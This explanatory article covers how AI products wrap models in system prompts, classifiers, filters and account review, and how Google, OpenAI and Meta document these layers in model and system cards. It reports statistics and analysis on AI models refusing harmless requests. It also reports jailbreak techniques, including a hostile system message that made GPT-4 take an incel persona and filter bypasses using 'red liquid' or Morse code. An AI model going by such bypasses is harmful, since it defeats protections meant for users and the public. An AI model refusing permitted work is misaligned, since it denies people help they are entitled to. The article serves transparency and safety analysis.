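# Safety filters, moderation and system prompts around AI models, and how developers document them

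## What surrounds a deployed model, and what a published card describes

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually offer their AI models to the public inside products, such as a chat app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests). The model itself is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In a product, the developer surrounds the model with other software that adds instructions to each conversation, screens requests and answers, and records how each account uses the service.

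Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each new model, reporting tests and known limits. A card may describe the network, the product or a mixture of the two, and the difference matters in practice. If a chat app declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the network may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the network. The user sees much the same message either way. But the filter is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads them and runs them at home gets only the trained refusal.

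Training-time safety measures, such as training a model to refuse, change the model's weights, while product-level mitigations operate outside the model during use without changing its weights. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI calls product-level measures "out-of-model mitigations" and gives safety filters and conditional system instructions as examples.

### One request through a chat product

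Suppose a user of a chat app asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, and most people who ask it want to avoid an accident, but it resembles questions about making toxic gas. Services differ in detail, but the question would follow roughly the path below, which combines parts that OpenAI and Google have described.

The app places a system prompt before the user's question and sends both to the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer, or from the business that built the app (the operator), and the model processes it and the user's words as one stretch of text. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for businesses that build on Google's Gemini models, gives "don't answer questions related to politics" as an example. A system prompt is easy to write and change, but it works only as far as the model follows it. Google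 Cloud warns that the model may not follow it, and that determined attackers may bypass the instructions with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) or prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model processes).

An attacker who controls the system prompt can also use it to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which accompanied the GPT-4 language model in March 2023, described hostile system messages as one of the most effective ways of breaking the model at the time. In its example, a system message assigned GPT-4 the views of an incel "for academic purposes", and the model then answered a question about women from that viewpoint.

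Some products also rewrite the user's prompt, which changes what the user gets without changing the model's weights. When OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, the chatbot turned each request into a longer prompt for the image model, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports a small experiment on this rewriting. To get more varied pictures of people, the company scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The original system prompt scored 60.8 and a tuned one 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the extra step would have made the system slower and more complex.

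The question about cleaning products then reaches an input classifier, which labels text as allowed or not. The classifier is either a separate, usually smaller model or a probe, a simple detector attached to the main model's internal signals. It normally scores the text for each category of harm and compares the score with a threshold. If the developer sets the threshold low, the classifier may flag the question as dangerous chemistry. DALL·E 3 had both input classifiers and blocklists of forbidden words. Not every system screens input. Google Cloud's configurable filters check only responses, so a customer who also wants to screen prompts has to add another tool, such as a second call to a small Gemini model with instructions to judge whether the text is safe. That call costs money and slows the answer down.

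If the request passes, the model produces a reply, which may be a refusal. An output classifier then checks the reply before the user sees it, because a prompt that looks innocent can still produce harmful output. Testers of early DALL·E 3 versions found that they could get around a filter that would have caught "blood" by asking for "red liquid", and OpenAI concluded that input classifiers needed other layers behind them.

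When a classifier flags something, the product can respond in several ways. The simplest is to block the request and show the user a refusal or an error message. DALL·E 3 could also resubmit the prompt with a special flag and use the racy-image classifier to steer image generation away from whatever had triggered it. Some newer chat products pass the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Our user would then still get an answer about bleach and ammonia, but from a weaker model.

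Developers also review records of use after a model has replied. OpenAI described a mix of automated detection and human review for GPT-4. Users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke its policies could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Reviewers also checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content, and the company investigated odd patterns in API traffic to find new kinds of abuse. Google likewise evaluates logs after launch and combines automated systems with human review. This monitoring can take a user's history into account, unlike a filter that handles one message at a time. For example, twenty questions about solvents, ventilation and protective masks may form a worrying pattern even if each is innocent alone. However, the model has usually answered before anyone acts on the account.

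### Measures inside the weights

Training-time measures begin with the data. For GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic content, and removed them before training. Such filtering can have side effects that no later setting undoes. For DALL·E 3, the company relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and used narrower ones instead. Women had appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images the broad filters caught, and removing those images had biased the model against generating women.

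The next step is training on behaviour, which OpenAI did for GPT-4 mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers wrote model answers, and the network learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of its outputs, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-4 to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. If trainers rank refusals of certain requests highly, the model learns to refuse those requests.

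As a refinement, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a classifier. Given an output and a written rubric, it sorted the output into classes such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals on prompts known to be harmful and answers on prompts known to be safe. A classifier can thus belong to either group of measures, because its judgements can affect the model's weights during training or it can screen traffic in a live product without changing them.

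OpenAI's reason for wanting safety measures both in the model and around it is that model-level safety somewhat reduces reliance on monitoring and filters but affects every use of the model, and what counts as harmful depends on the setting. For example, "I will kill you" is inappropriate in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a novel. An operator can set a filter or system prompt for one setting without changing the others.

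Several practical differences follow from where a measure sits.

| | Training-time measures | System prompt | Input and output classifiers | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it travel with the weights? | Yes | No | No, unless the developer releases the classifier too | No |
| Can the developer change it in hours? | Rarely: it takes more training and new tests | Yes, by editing text | Thresholds and blocklists, yes; retraining takes longer | Rules, yes; human review takes staff time |
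| Who can switch it off? | Anyone who holds the weights can weaken it by further training | Whoever writes the prompt, often the operator | The company that runs the service, or a customer to whom it gives the setting | The company that runs the service |
| How does it fail? | Jailbreaks; refusal of innocent requests | The model ignores it, or an attacker overrides it | Missed harm; blocked harmless requests | It acts late, often after repeated misuse |

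A single service may let customers adjust some filters but not others. Google Cloud lets customers choose, for each category of harm, whether to block content with even a low probability of being harmful or only content with a high probability. Customers cannot change its protections against child sexual abuse material and the recitation of copyrighted text. Two businesses can therefore use the same Gemini model in products that behave differently but share these fixed protections.

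When a developer publishes open weights, anyone can download and run the model without the developer's product around it. Training is then the only layer that remains, and it is not secure. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card says that fine-tuning (further training on additional data) could modify the model's behaviour, while its underlying capabilities, including the capability to produce harmful content, stayed latent. The card also reports that the launch version was still vulnerable to jailbreaks after training, and that the early version sometimes refused innocuous requests.

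### Why figures for the model and the filter do not give the figure for the product

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. When each is tested alone, the model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and answers 10, while the classifier flags 95 and misses 5. The classifier also flags 0.5% of the harmless requests. Both results look good, and a developer might publish them in a card. How many harmful requests get an answer when the model and classifier work together?

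A harmful request gets through only if the model and the classifier both miss it, so everything depends on the overlap between the model's 10 misses and the classifier's 5. If the misses are independent, meaning that a request which defeats the model is no more likely than any other to defeat the classifier, the average number is

100 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

If the classifier's 5 misses are all among the model's 10, then 5 harmful requests get through, and the model's training adds nothing to what the classifier does alone. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, none gets through. The same two test results could therefore come from a product that stops 95% of harmful requests or from one that stops all of them.

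In practice, a model and its filters may not fail independently. Google Cloud describes its content filters as a layer independent of the model and therefore robust against jailbreaks. Such filters are built separately, so a text that persuades the model to break its rules need not affect them. But the failures of the two can still be statistically related, because one disguise can defeat both. After the engineer Shane Jones pointed it out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through DALL·E 3 from Morse code prompts that it refused in plain English. A text filter that cannot handle Morse code would miss those prompts too. Attackers also keep trying until something gets through the whole product, then share what worked, so the harmful requests a service receives are not a random sample. A developer can reduce the overlap in failures by training its classifier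 on requests the model gets wrong, which would make shared failures rarer than if the two failed independently.

The classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. These are false positives, like the question about cleaning products. In total the classifier raises about 5,095 flags, of which 95, or just under 2%, are correct. This happens even when the classifier works as expected, because harmful requests are so rare that a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones.

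The classifier also prevents fewer than 95 harmful answers, because the model would have refused most of those requests anyway. If the classifier's misses are independent of the model's, the number of harmful answers falls from 10 to 0.5, and the service blocks about 526 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. If every harmful request the classifier misses is one the model would also answer, the number falls only from 10 to 5, and the service blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. The model might have refused some of these harmless requests itself, which would lower the ratio a little. A developer may well accept such a ratio to block instructions on nerve agents, but it would be absurd for rude jokes.

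The proportions in the example are plausible. OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that early users of its previous image generator had made more than 3 million images. The news site The Decoder reported that 450 of them broke the content rules, or about 150 per million. This figure counts images rather than requests, so it excludes anything the filters had already stopped.

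Some developers have published false positive rates higher than 0.5%. The final version of DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images caught 88.1% of the racy images in one test set and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones. These results depend on the test set, which need not resemble everyday traffic. The same classifier caught 93.9% on images from the early trial and 78.1% on 64 hard cases, many of which had only a small offensive area. An early version had caught 1.6% of the hard cases.

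OpenAI also reported a result for something closer to the whole product. On a set of prompts designed to draw out unintended racy images, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. No one could have predicted this rate from the classifier's scores, because it also depends on the image model and the steering between the two. The rate also doesn't hold everywhere DALL·E 3 runs. Outside testers used the system through the API and through ChatGPT, and OpenAI noted that the two sometimes had different system-level mitigations and could give different results.

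In its chapter on model mitigations, the GPT-4 card reports two improvements that it attributes to training. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and on a standard set of sentence openings it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The chapter on system safety covers policies, classifiers and enforcement but gives no rate for any of them. One of the card's tests also used OpenAI's own moderation classifier to count bad outputs. If the same classifier later guards the product, the test leaves out the harmful answers that the product's filter would also miss.

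To get a figure for the product, a developer has to test it with its safeguards on. Testing with the safeguards off shows what a person could obtain from the model if the filters failed or were absent. Either result can mislead readers if the card doesn't say which set-up was tested.

### Where model cards and system cards come from

The model card is older than today's chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record. The group, most of whom worked at Google, worried that researchers had discovered biases in commercial systems such as face detectors only after companies had deployed them, and that buyers could not tell beforehand which people a model would work badly for.

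The proposed card has nine parts: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its most distinctive requirement is that developers break results down by group, such as by age and gender together, since a good average can hide a bad result for older men. The prompt about mitigations covers those the developer used "during model development", so a filter that a company adds to the finished product has no obvious place on the card.

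One of the paper's two worked examples is a moderation filter, the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. Its card lists support for human moderators among the intended uses and rules out fully automated moderation. It also compares two versions of the classifier, the first of which performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A filter's false positives can therefore affect particular groups of people, a risk that OpenAI raised again in 2023 with the example of a harmless love story that a classifier labels unsafe because its characters are queer.

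Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers of classifiers to report four kinds of error, including the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. That rate is over 98% for the imaginary classifier with 5,000 false positives. The classifiers around a chatbot are also trained models, so the original proposal would allow a developer to give each one its own card.

Model cards suit general-purpose models less well than they suited face detectors. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting evaluations, notes that the guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

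Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced a different problem. Its services rank posts using many models at once, along with ordinary code and human reviewers, so separate model cards would not explain why a given post appears at the top of someone's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that predicts what is in a picture. The classifier may help remove harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another, and a card for the classifier alone would not show how a given system uses it.

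The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposes a system card that includes model cards as one component. Its opening page would have a diagram of the system's components and links to a model card for each model. The system card would also summarize the performance of the parts that are not machine learning, such as human review, and include a demonstration in which the reader follows an actual input through the system and can alter it to see what changes.

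They also foresaw two problems. A system changes whenever someone retrains or replaces a part, so its card goes out of date unless people keep revising it by hand. A precise description may help an attacker reverse-engineer the system, so they suggested giving different readers different levels of detail. Both problems are worse for safety filters, which a developer may adjust within hours and which some users try to defeat.

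Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed. In June 2023 the company announced 22 system cards (Fortune, 2023), which also explained ranking and recommendation on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI also applied the idea to generative models. In April 2022 it published a document on the DALL·E 2 preview that covered its risks and, according to a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "mitigations aimed at addressing those risks". OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page says that the product had filters for text prompts and uploaded images from the start, along with automated and human monitoring. Later in 2022 the company changed how the generator portrayed people when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified neither race nor gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that OpenAI applied this technique "at the system level", and that users in an internal evaluation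 were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A card that described only the network would have omitted this change, even though it visibly affected the images users received.

The GPT-4 card followed in March 2023, attached to the model's technical report, where OpenAI (2023) called it "extensive". It runs to about thirty pages before the references, while Mitchell's group had one or two in mind. In a footnote, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that the document "often takes the system level of analysis", where the system includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

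The meaning of "system" changed between Meta's card and OpenAI's. Meta used the word for a set of models and other parts that together produce a ranking, and its card was meant to explain how they interact. OpenAI applied it to one model with safeguards around it, in a card that mainly reported risks and what the company had done about them. Much of the GPT-4 card, however, compares two versions of the network itself: GPT-4-early, with minimal safety training, and GPT-4-launch. Later OpenAI cards covered more of the product. The DALL·E 3 card lists its layers of mitigation under the heading "Mitigation Stack", and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, covers access by invitation, limits on uploads and stricter moderation of content that involves minors.

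Developers have no standard names for these documents. OpenAI's GPT-4 card lists the DALL·E 2 document as "Risks and Limitations", while its DALL·E 3 card links to the same document as a system card. In *Blueprints of Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) surveyed current practice and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, Google publishes model cards with separate safety documents, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve the same purpose as a system card. They expect the lack of a common structure to confuse companies that try to compare products.

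A card's label doesn't settle what it covers, either. Google's model cards for Gemini mention product filtering in a single line, and OpenAI, which normally writes system cards, published a "model card" for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Mitchell and colleagues thought model cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

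## Google's Gemini model cards: one line on safety filtering

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, publishes a model card with each new release. The eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared in November, the same month as the model. Google promises in the opening lines to provide information on the model's limits, mitigation approaches and safety performance.

The card lists six mitigations. Four change the model's weights: filtering the training data, conditional pre-training (which usually means labelling training text so that the model learns to distinguish kinds of content), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The fifth, "safety policies and desiderata", is a set of rules for what the model should and shouldn't produce. The sixth is "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Google gives no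 further detail in the card, such as what the filters look for, whether they screen prompts, answers or both, or how often they make mistakes. The phrase "safety filtering" also appears in the section on training data, where it refers to cleaning the data before training, a separate measure from the filters around the finished model.

The single line on filtering also has to cover all six channels that the card lists for Gemini 3 Pro: the Gemini app, Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform, Google AI Studio, the Gemini API, AI Mode in Google Search, and Antigravity, a coding tool. Google decides which filters apply in the Gemini app and AI Mode, while a business that builds on Vertex AI or the API makes some of those decisions itself.

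### Safety results without a baseline

In the card, Google DeepMind reports the results of five automated safety tests, each as a percentage-point change from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lower score is better on every test except tone.

| What the test measures | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of safety policy, text prompts | −10.4 | Better |
| Breaches of safety policy, several languages | +0.2 | Slightly worse |
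| Breaches of safety policy, image prompts | +3.1 | Worse |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | Worse |

Gemini 3 Pro had more unjustified refusals than its predecessor, and more breaches in two of the three policy tests. Google's summary still says that it outperforms its predecessor on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". Google calls all three increases "non-egregious". Its staff reviewed the flagged content by hand and concluded that the increases were overwhelmingly either minor or mistakes by the automated test.

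The table has no starting values. If the first score is the share of answers that break a policy, a fall of 10.4 points could be from 12% to 1.6%, or from 40% to 29.6%. Readers can infer only that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least 10.4% of the test, since a rate can't be negative. OpenAI's figures for toxic text in the GPT-4 card were more informative because they gave the rate for each model.

Google also doesn't state whether any filters were active during these tests. Some details suggest that it tested the model alone. Google calls the tests development evaluations, which it runs throughout and after training to monitor the model's progress. One of them scores the tone of refusals, and a filter's block has no tone to score, because the Gemini API returns an error code and Google Cloud empties the response. But filters could still have blocked other answers if the tone test covered only the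 model's own refusals. And if the testers used the public API at its default settings, some filters would have been on and others off.

If the filters were off during testing, the 10.4-point fall measures an improvement in the model, and an operator can add filters on top. If they were on, part of the fall could come from a better filter, in which case an operator who switched that filter off would get less protection than the table suggests.

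### What operators can change

Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Safety and content filters*, gives details of the filters that the model cards leave out. It describes classifiers for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. It then converts both to "negligible", "low", "medium" or "high". Under the API's default method, either score can trigger a block if it reaches the customer's threshold.

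Google Cloud lists these filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google's *Safety settings*, the equivalent page for the Gemini API, lists the same default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and Google's reason is "the model's inherent safety". In an older version of that page, the default was to block content with a medium or higher probability of harm. An app that relied on the old default could therefore lose its filter when it moved to Gemini 3 Pro, unless its developers set a threshold. If a business leaves the settings alone, the "safety filtering" in the model card consists only of the fixed filters that customers cannot change.

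A code sample from Google Cloud shows how much the threshold matters. The system prompt tells Gemini 3.5 Flash to "Be as mean as possible", and the request is for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every category at the strictest threshold, the response comes back empty. The filter scored the reply 0.72 for the probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and rated both as medium. Under Google's definitions, the next threshold would also block the reply, but the most lenient one and the default would let it through. The block looks like a false positive, since Google defines harassment as comments that target another individual and these were meant for the universe.

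An operator can change the product through both the system prompt and the filter thresholds, and the model card records neither. Suppose a school's homework helper and a studio that writes dialogue for a violent video game both use Gemini 3 Pro. The school blocks anything with even a low probability of harm. The studio leaves the filters off, and Google gives game dialogue as a case where a developer may want to allow more "dangerous" content. Both products have the same eight-page model card, so a parent who reads it to find out what the homework helper might tell a child won't learn how the school set the filters.

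The customer documentation also has gaps and contradictions. One part of the Cloud page still lists "block medium and above" as the default, although Google Cloud also says elsewhere that the adjustable filters are off by default. In its overview of safety tools, Google Cloud says these filters apply only to responses, but on the Gemini API page Google describes errors for blocked inputs.

The pages also differ on what the fixed protections cover. Google Cloud lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Firebase app platform, adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and describes the protections as always active on all prompts and responses. The pages therefore give different impressions of whether a filter against weapons instructions applies to every use of Gemini.

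None of these pages gives an error rate. Google Cloud acknowledges only that the adjustable filters may occasionally block harmless content or miss harmful content. Customers could partly measure this themselves by running test prompts with a setting called BLOCK_NONE, which returns the filter's scores without blocking anything, and counting the mistakes at each threshold. But Google Cloud doesn't offer that setting to all users of its generally available models. The fixed filters are harder to study because they can't be set to return scores without blocking.

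Google could publish error rates for the adjustable filters in a model card without the card quickly going out of date, a problem Procope and colleagues foresaw for system cards. Google Cloud doesn't update these filters for a model it has already released, and keeps any changes for future models. A card written at launch could give the filters' error rates at each threshold, and the figures would hold for as long as the model stayed in service. Operators could then use them to choose a threshold.

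### What the safety reports add

The Gemini 3 Pro card links to a longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The report compares the model with critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. On its safety page, Google DeepMind describes the model cards as summaries and directs readers to its Frontier Safety Framework reports for full evaluation results and mitigation plans.

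The report gives figures for Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 newer, more realistic challenges. The passage on safeguards against misuse is about a page long and contains no figures. Google writes that its guardrails "may include" filters on queries, fine-tuning, and the filtering and processing of inputs, wording that doesn't specify which of these it used.

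Google DeepMind explains what the safeguards should let through. A response breaks the rules if it concretely helps with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. For example, the model may analyse a publicly known software vulnerability or discuss how to write secure code. This explanation is more detailed than the model card, and it would help a security researcher understand why a request failed. Google also says that red teams (testers who act as attackers) continually probe the safeguards, including with jailbreaks meant to work on any request, but it doesn't publish how often these attacks succeed.

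Google's case for launching Gemini 3 Pro may explain why it says so little about safety filtering. The company approved the model because it had not reached any critical capability level, and it presents the safeguards in cyber and weapons as a precaution. If a model can't give enough help to cause severe harm even without filters, the filters' error rate matters less. But this reasoning requires tests with the safeguards off or at least weakened, and Google doesn't specify the set-up. The outside tests may have been run this way, since Google calls their results a baseline for anticipating how safety will improve "as we deploy further mitigations".

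The argument also gets weaker as models approach the critical levels. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which means that a model may reach the critical level before Google next assesses the risk. Google responded that it would keep deploying mitigations, which it judged to reduce the risk substantially, but readers have no figures to check that judgement.

Google's 2026 responsibility report covers more of the products but is no more specific about how well their filters work. According to the report, a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and separate reviews cover the many applications built on those models. This separation may be one reason the cards contain so little about filtering, since application teams can add safeguards after the model has passed its own review.

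In the Chrome browser, for example, Gemini can carry out tasks on web pages, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, blocks actions that don't match what the user wants. A classifier checks each page for prompt injection, and the user has to confirm payments. Google describes these safeguards but gives no error rates for the critic or the classifier. Chrome was not among the six channels listed in the Gemini 3 Pro card.

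### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cards that followed

Critics had complained about the Gemini cards before Gemini 3. In March 2025 Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, although Google had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming".

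The six-page card came out about three weeks after the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He particularly objected to the lack of red-teaming results, such as those from attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. He suspected that Google had either released the model before finishing its safety tests or adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users.

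Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the 2.5 Pro family fully available, and that it would do so "once per model family". The May update of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeated that policy. Bankston worried that Google might no longer publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they come from.

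His criticism, as Kahn and Nolan reported it, was about tests of the model, so Google could have addressed all of it and still given the filters a single line. Google did better on timing with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the model card and the frontier safety report in the month of the release.

Later models in the Gemini 3 series have also had their own cards and safety results, so Bankston's fear has not come true for them. But Google hasn't written a new description of the safeguards each time. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, the entry on risks and mitigations only refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, as do the entries on training data, known limitations and safety policies. Yet Google had changed the list of channels, removing AI Mode and adding NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents. The card therefore refers readers who want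 to know about NotebookLM's filters to a line that Google wrote for a different set of products. Google also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for its frontier safeguards, even though it found in new tests that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, similarly relies on the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash and has no entry on risks and mitigations. It mentions updated safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't describe what changed. These safeguards mattered more by this time, because some of the experts who tested the model had obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of two weapons scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold in this area but not the critical level. Readers again have to look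 outside the card for the details, in the separate frontier safety report that Google published for Gemini 3.7.

Readers can't track the safety scores from card to card, because Google revises its tests over time and warns in each card that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by at most 0.33 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on text prompts, but readers can't add up such changes to see how the series has developed since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind did make the 3.7 Flash table easier to read by marking whether a higher or lower score is better in each row.

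Google still uses the label "model card" for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all the company's cards, lists Argon's as updated on 13 October 2026. Google's guide for Firebase developers lists Argon among the models with adjustable filters, so operators can still change how the product filters content by editing a few lines in their own apps. DeepMind's index includes cards for two versions of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Google releases with open weights, but none for the classifiers that screen Gemini's traffic.

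## OpenAI: system cards for hosted models, a model card for gpt-oss

Google uses the label "model card" both for Gemini, which it offers through its own products, and for models that anyone can download. OpenAI normally publishes system cards, but in August 2025 it published a model card for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models.

OpenAI says it published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) as "a model card, rather than a system card" because many other organisations would build and maintain the systems in which the models run. Those organisations make their own safety decisions, and OpenAI warns that some will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own API and products.

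If a hospital runs gpt-oss-120b on its own servers to summarise patient notes, nothing screens the requests or answers unless the hospital installs a filter, and nobody at OpenAI reviews the traffic. OpenAI can't describe the hospital's safeguards in a system card because it doesn't know what they are.

OpenAI can describe how it trained the gpt-oss models. It filtered harmful content out of the training data, in particular hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for its earlier model GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests through deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to reason about written safety policies before it answers. It also taught them that when instructions conflict, system messages take priority over the app developer's instructions, which take priority over the user's. A hospital running the model, for example,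 can use this order to limit what its staff can do with it, but an attacker who downloads the weights can also write the system message.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework sets a "High" threshold in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The standard version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below the threshold in all three.

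OpenAI then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as it could make it in two categories: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. It kept the resulting versions in-house and tested them on tasks such as troubleshooting virology experiments and breaking into practice computer systems. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either category, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own advanced training tools. Outside experts commented on the method, and an appendix to the card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI followed and which it didn't.

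This test suits a model released without a product because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and teach the model new skills, and OpenAI can't block the account, improve a filter or take the weights back. A test of how often the standard version refuses would still be useful to the hospital, whose staff are unlikely to retrain the model, but it would reveal little about what a determined attacker could get from a retrained version.

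OpenAI also has more computing power and expertise than most attackers, so if it couldn't push the model to High, most of them probably couldn't either. But the result covers only the training methods that OpenAI tried in 2025, and the weights will remain available as methods and tools improve. OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger of the two models, which seems reasonable since the smaller one is generally weaker.

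OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model, without any special training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. This argument concerns the added risk of one release and depends on what other developers have already published. If every developer reasons this way, open models could become much more dangerous through a series of releases that each add only a little.

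### What OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a hosted model, keeping the weights and offering access through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the threshold above "High", in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

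OpenAI described the safeguards in three documents. *Path to Astra* (2026) appeared two days before the release. *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary, and the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on release day.

As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using other AI models to write jailbreaks for this training. It then tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks with the production safeguards off. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%.

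The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce the training data, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

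The training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, from about 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra in a separate biology test. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and considers it alongside the large improvement on dangerous requests. Both figures include only the model's own refusals, not harmless requests that a classifier would block.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90.00%. The lower score is closer to what a user would get from the model, while the higher one is a cautious estimate of its knowledge. For some of the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. This version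 is the closest equivalent in the Astra card to the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

One of Astra's safeguards is partly in the weights and partly in the product. OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary when it receives a signal from the product. The product sends this signal for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and the model then refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. Similarly, OpenAI trained the model to apply age-appropriate limits when a user is known or predicted by the product to be under 18. In both cases, the training would have little effect if the product didn't identify the right accounts.

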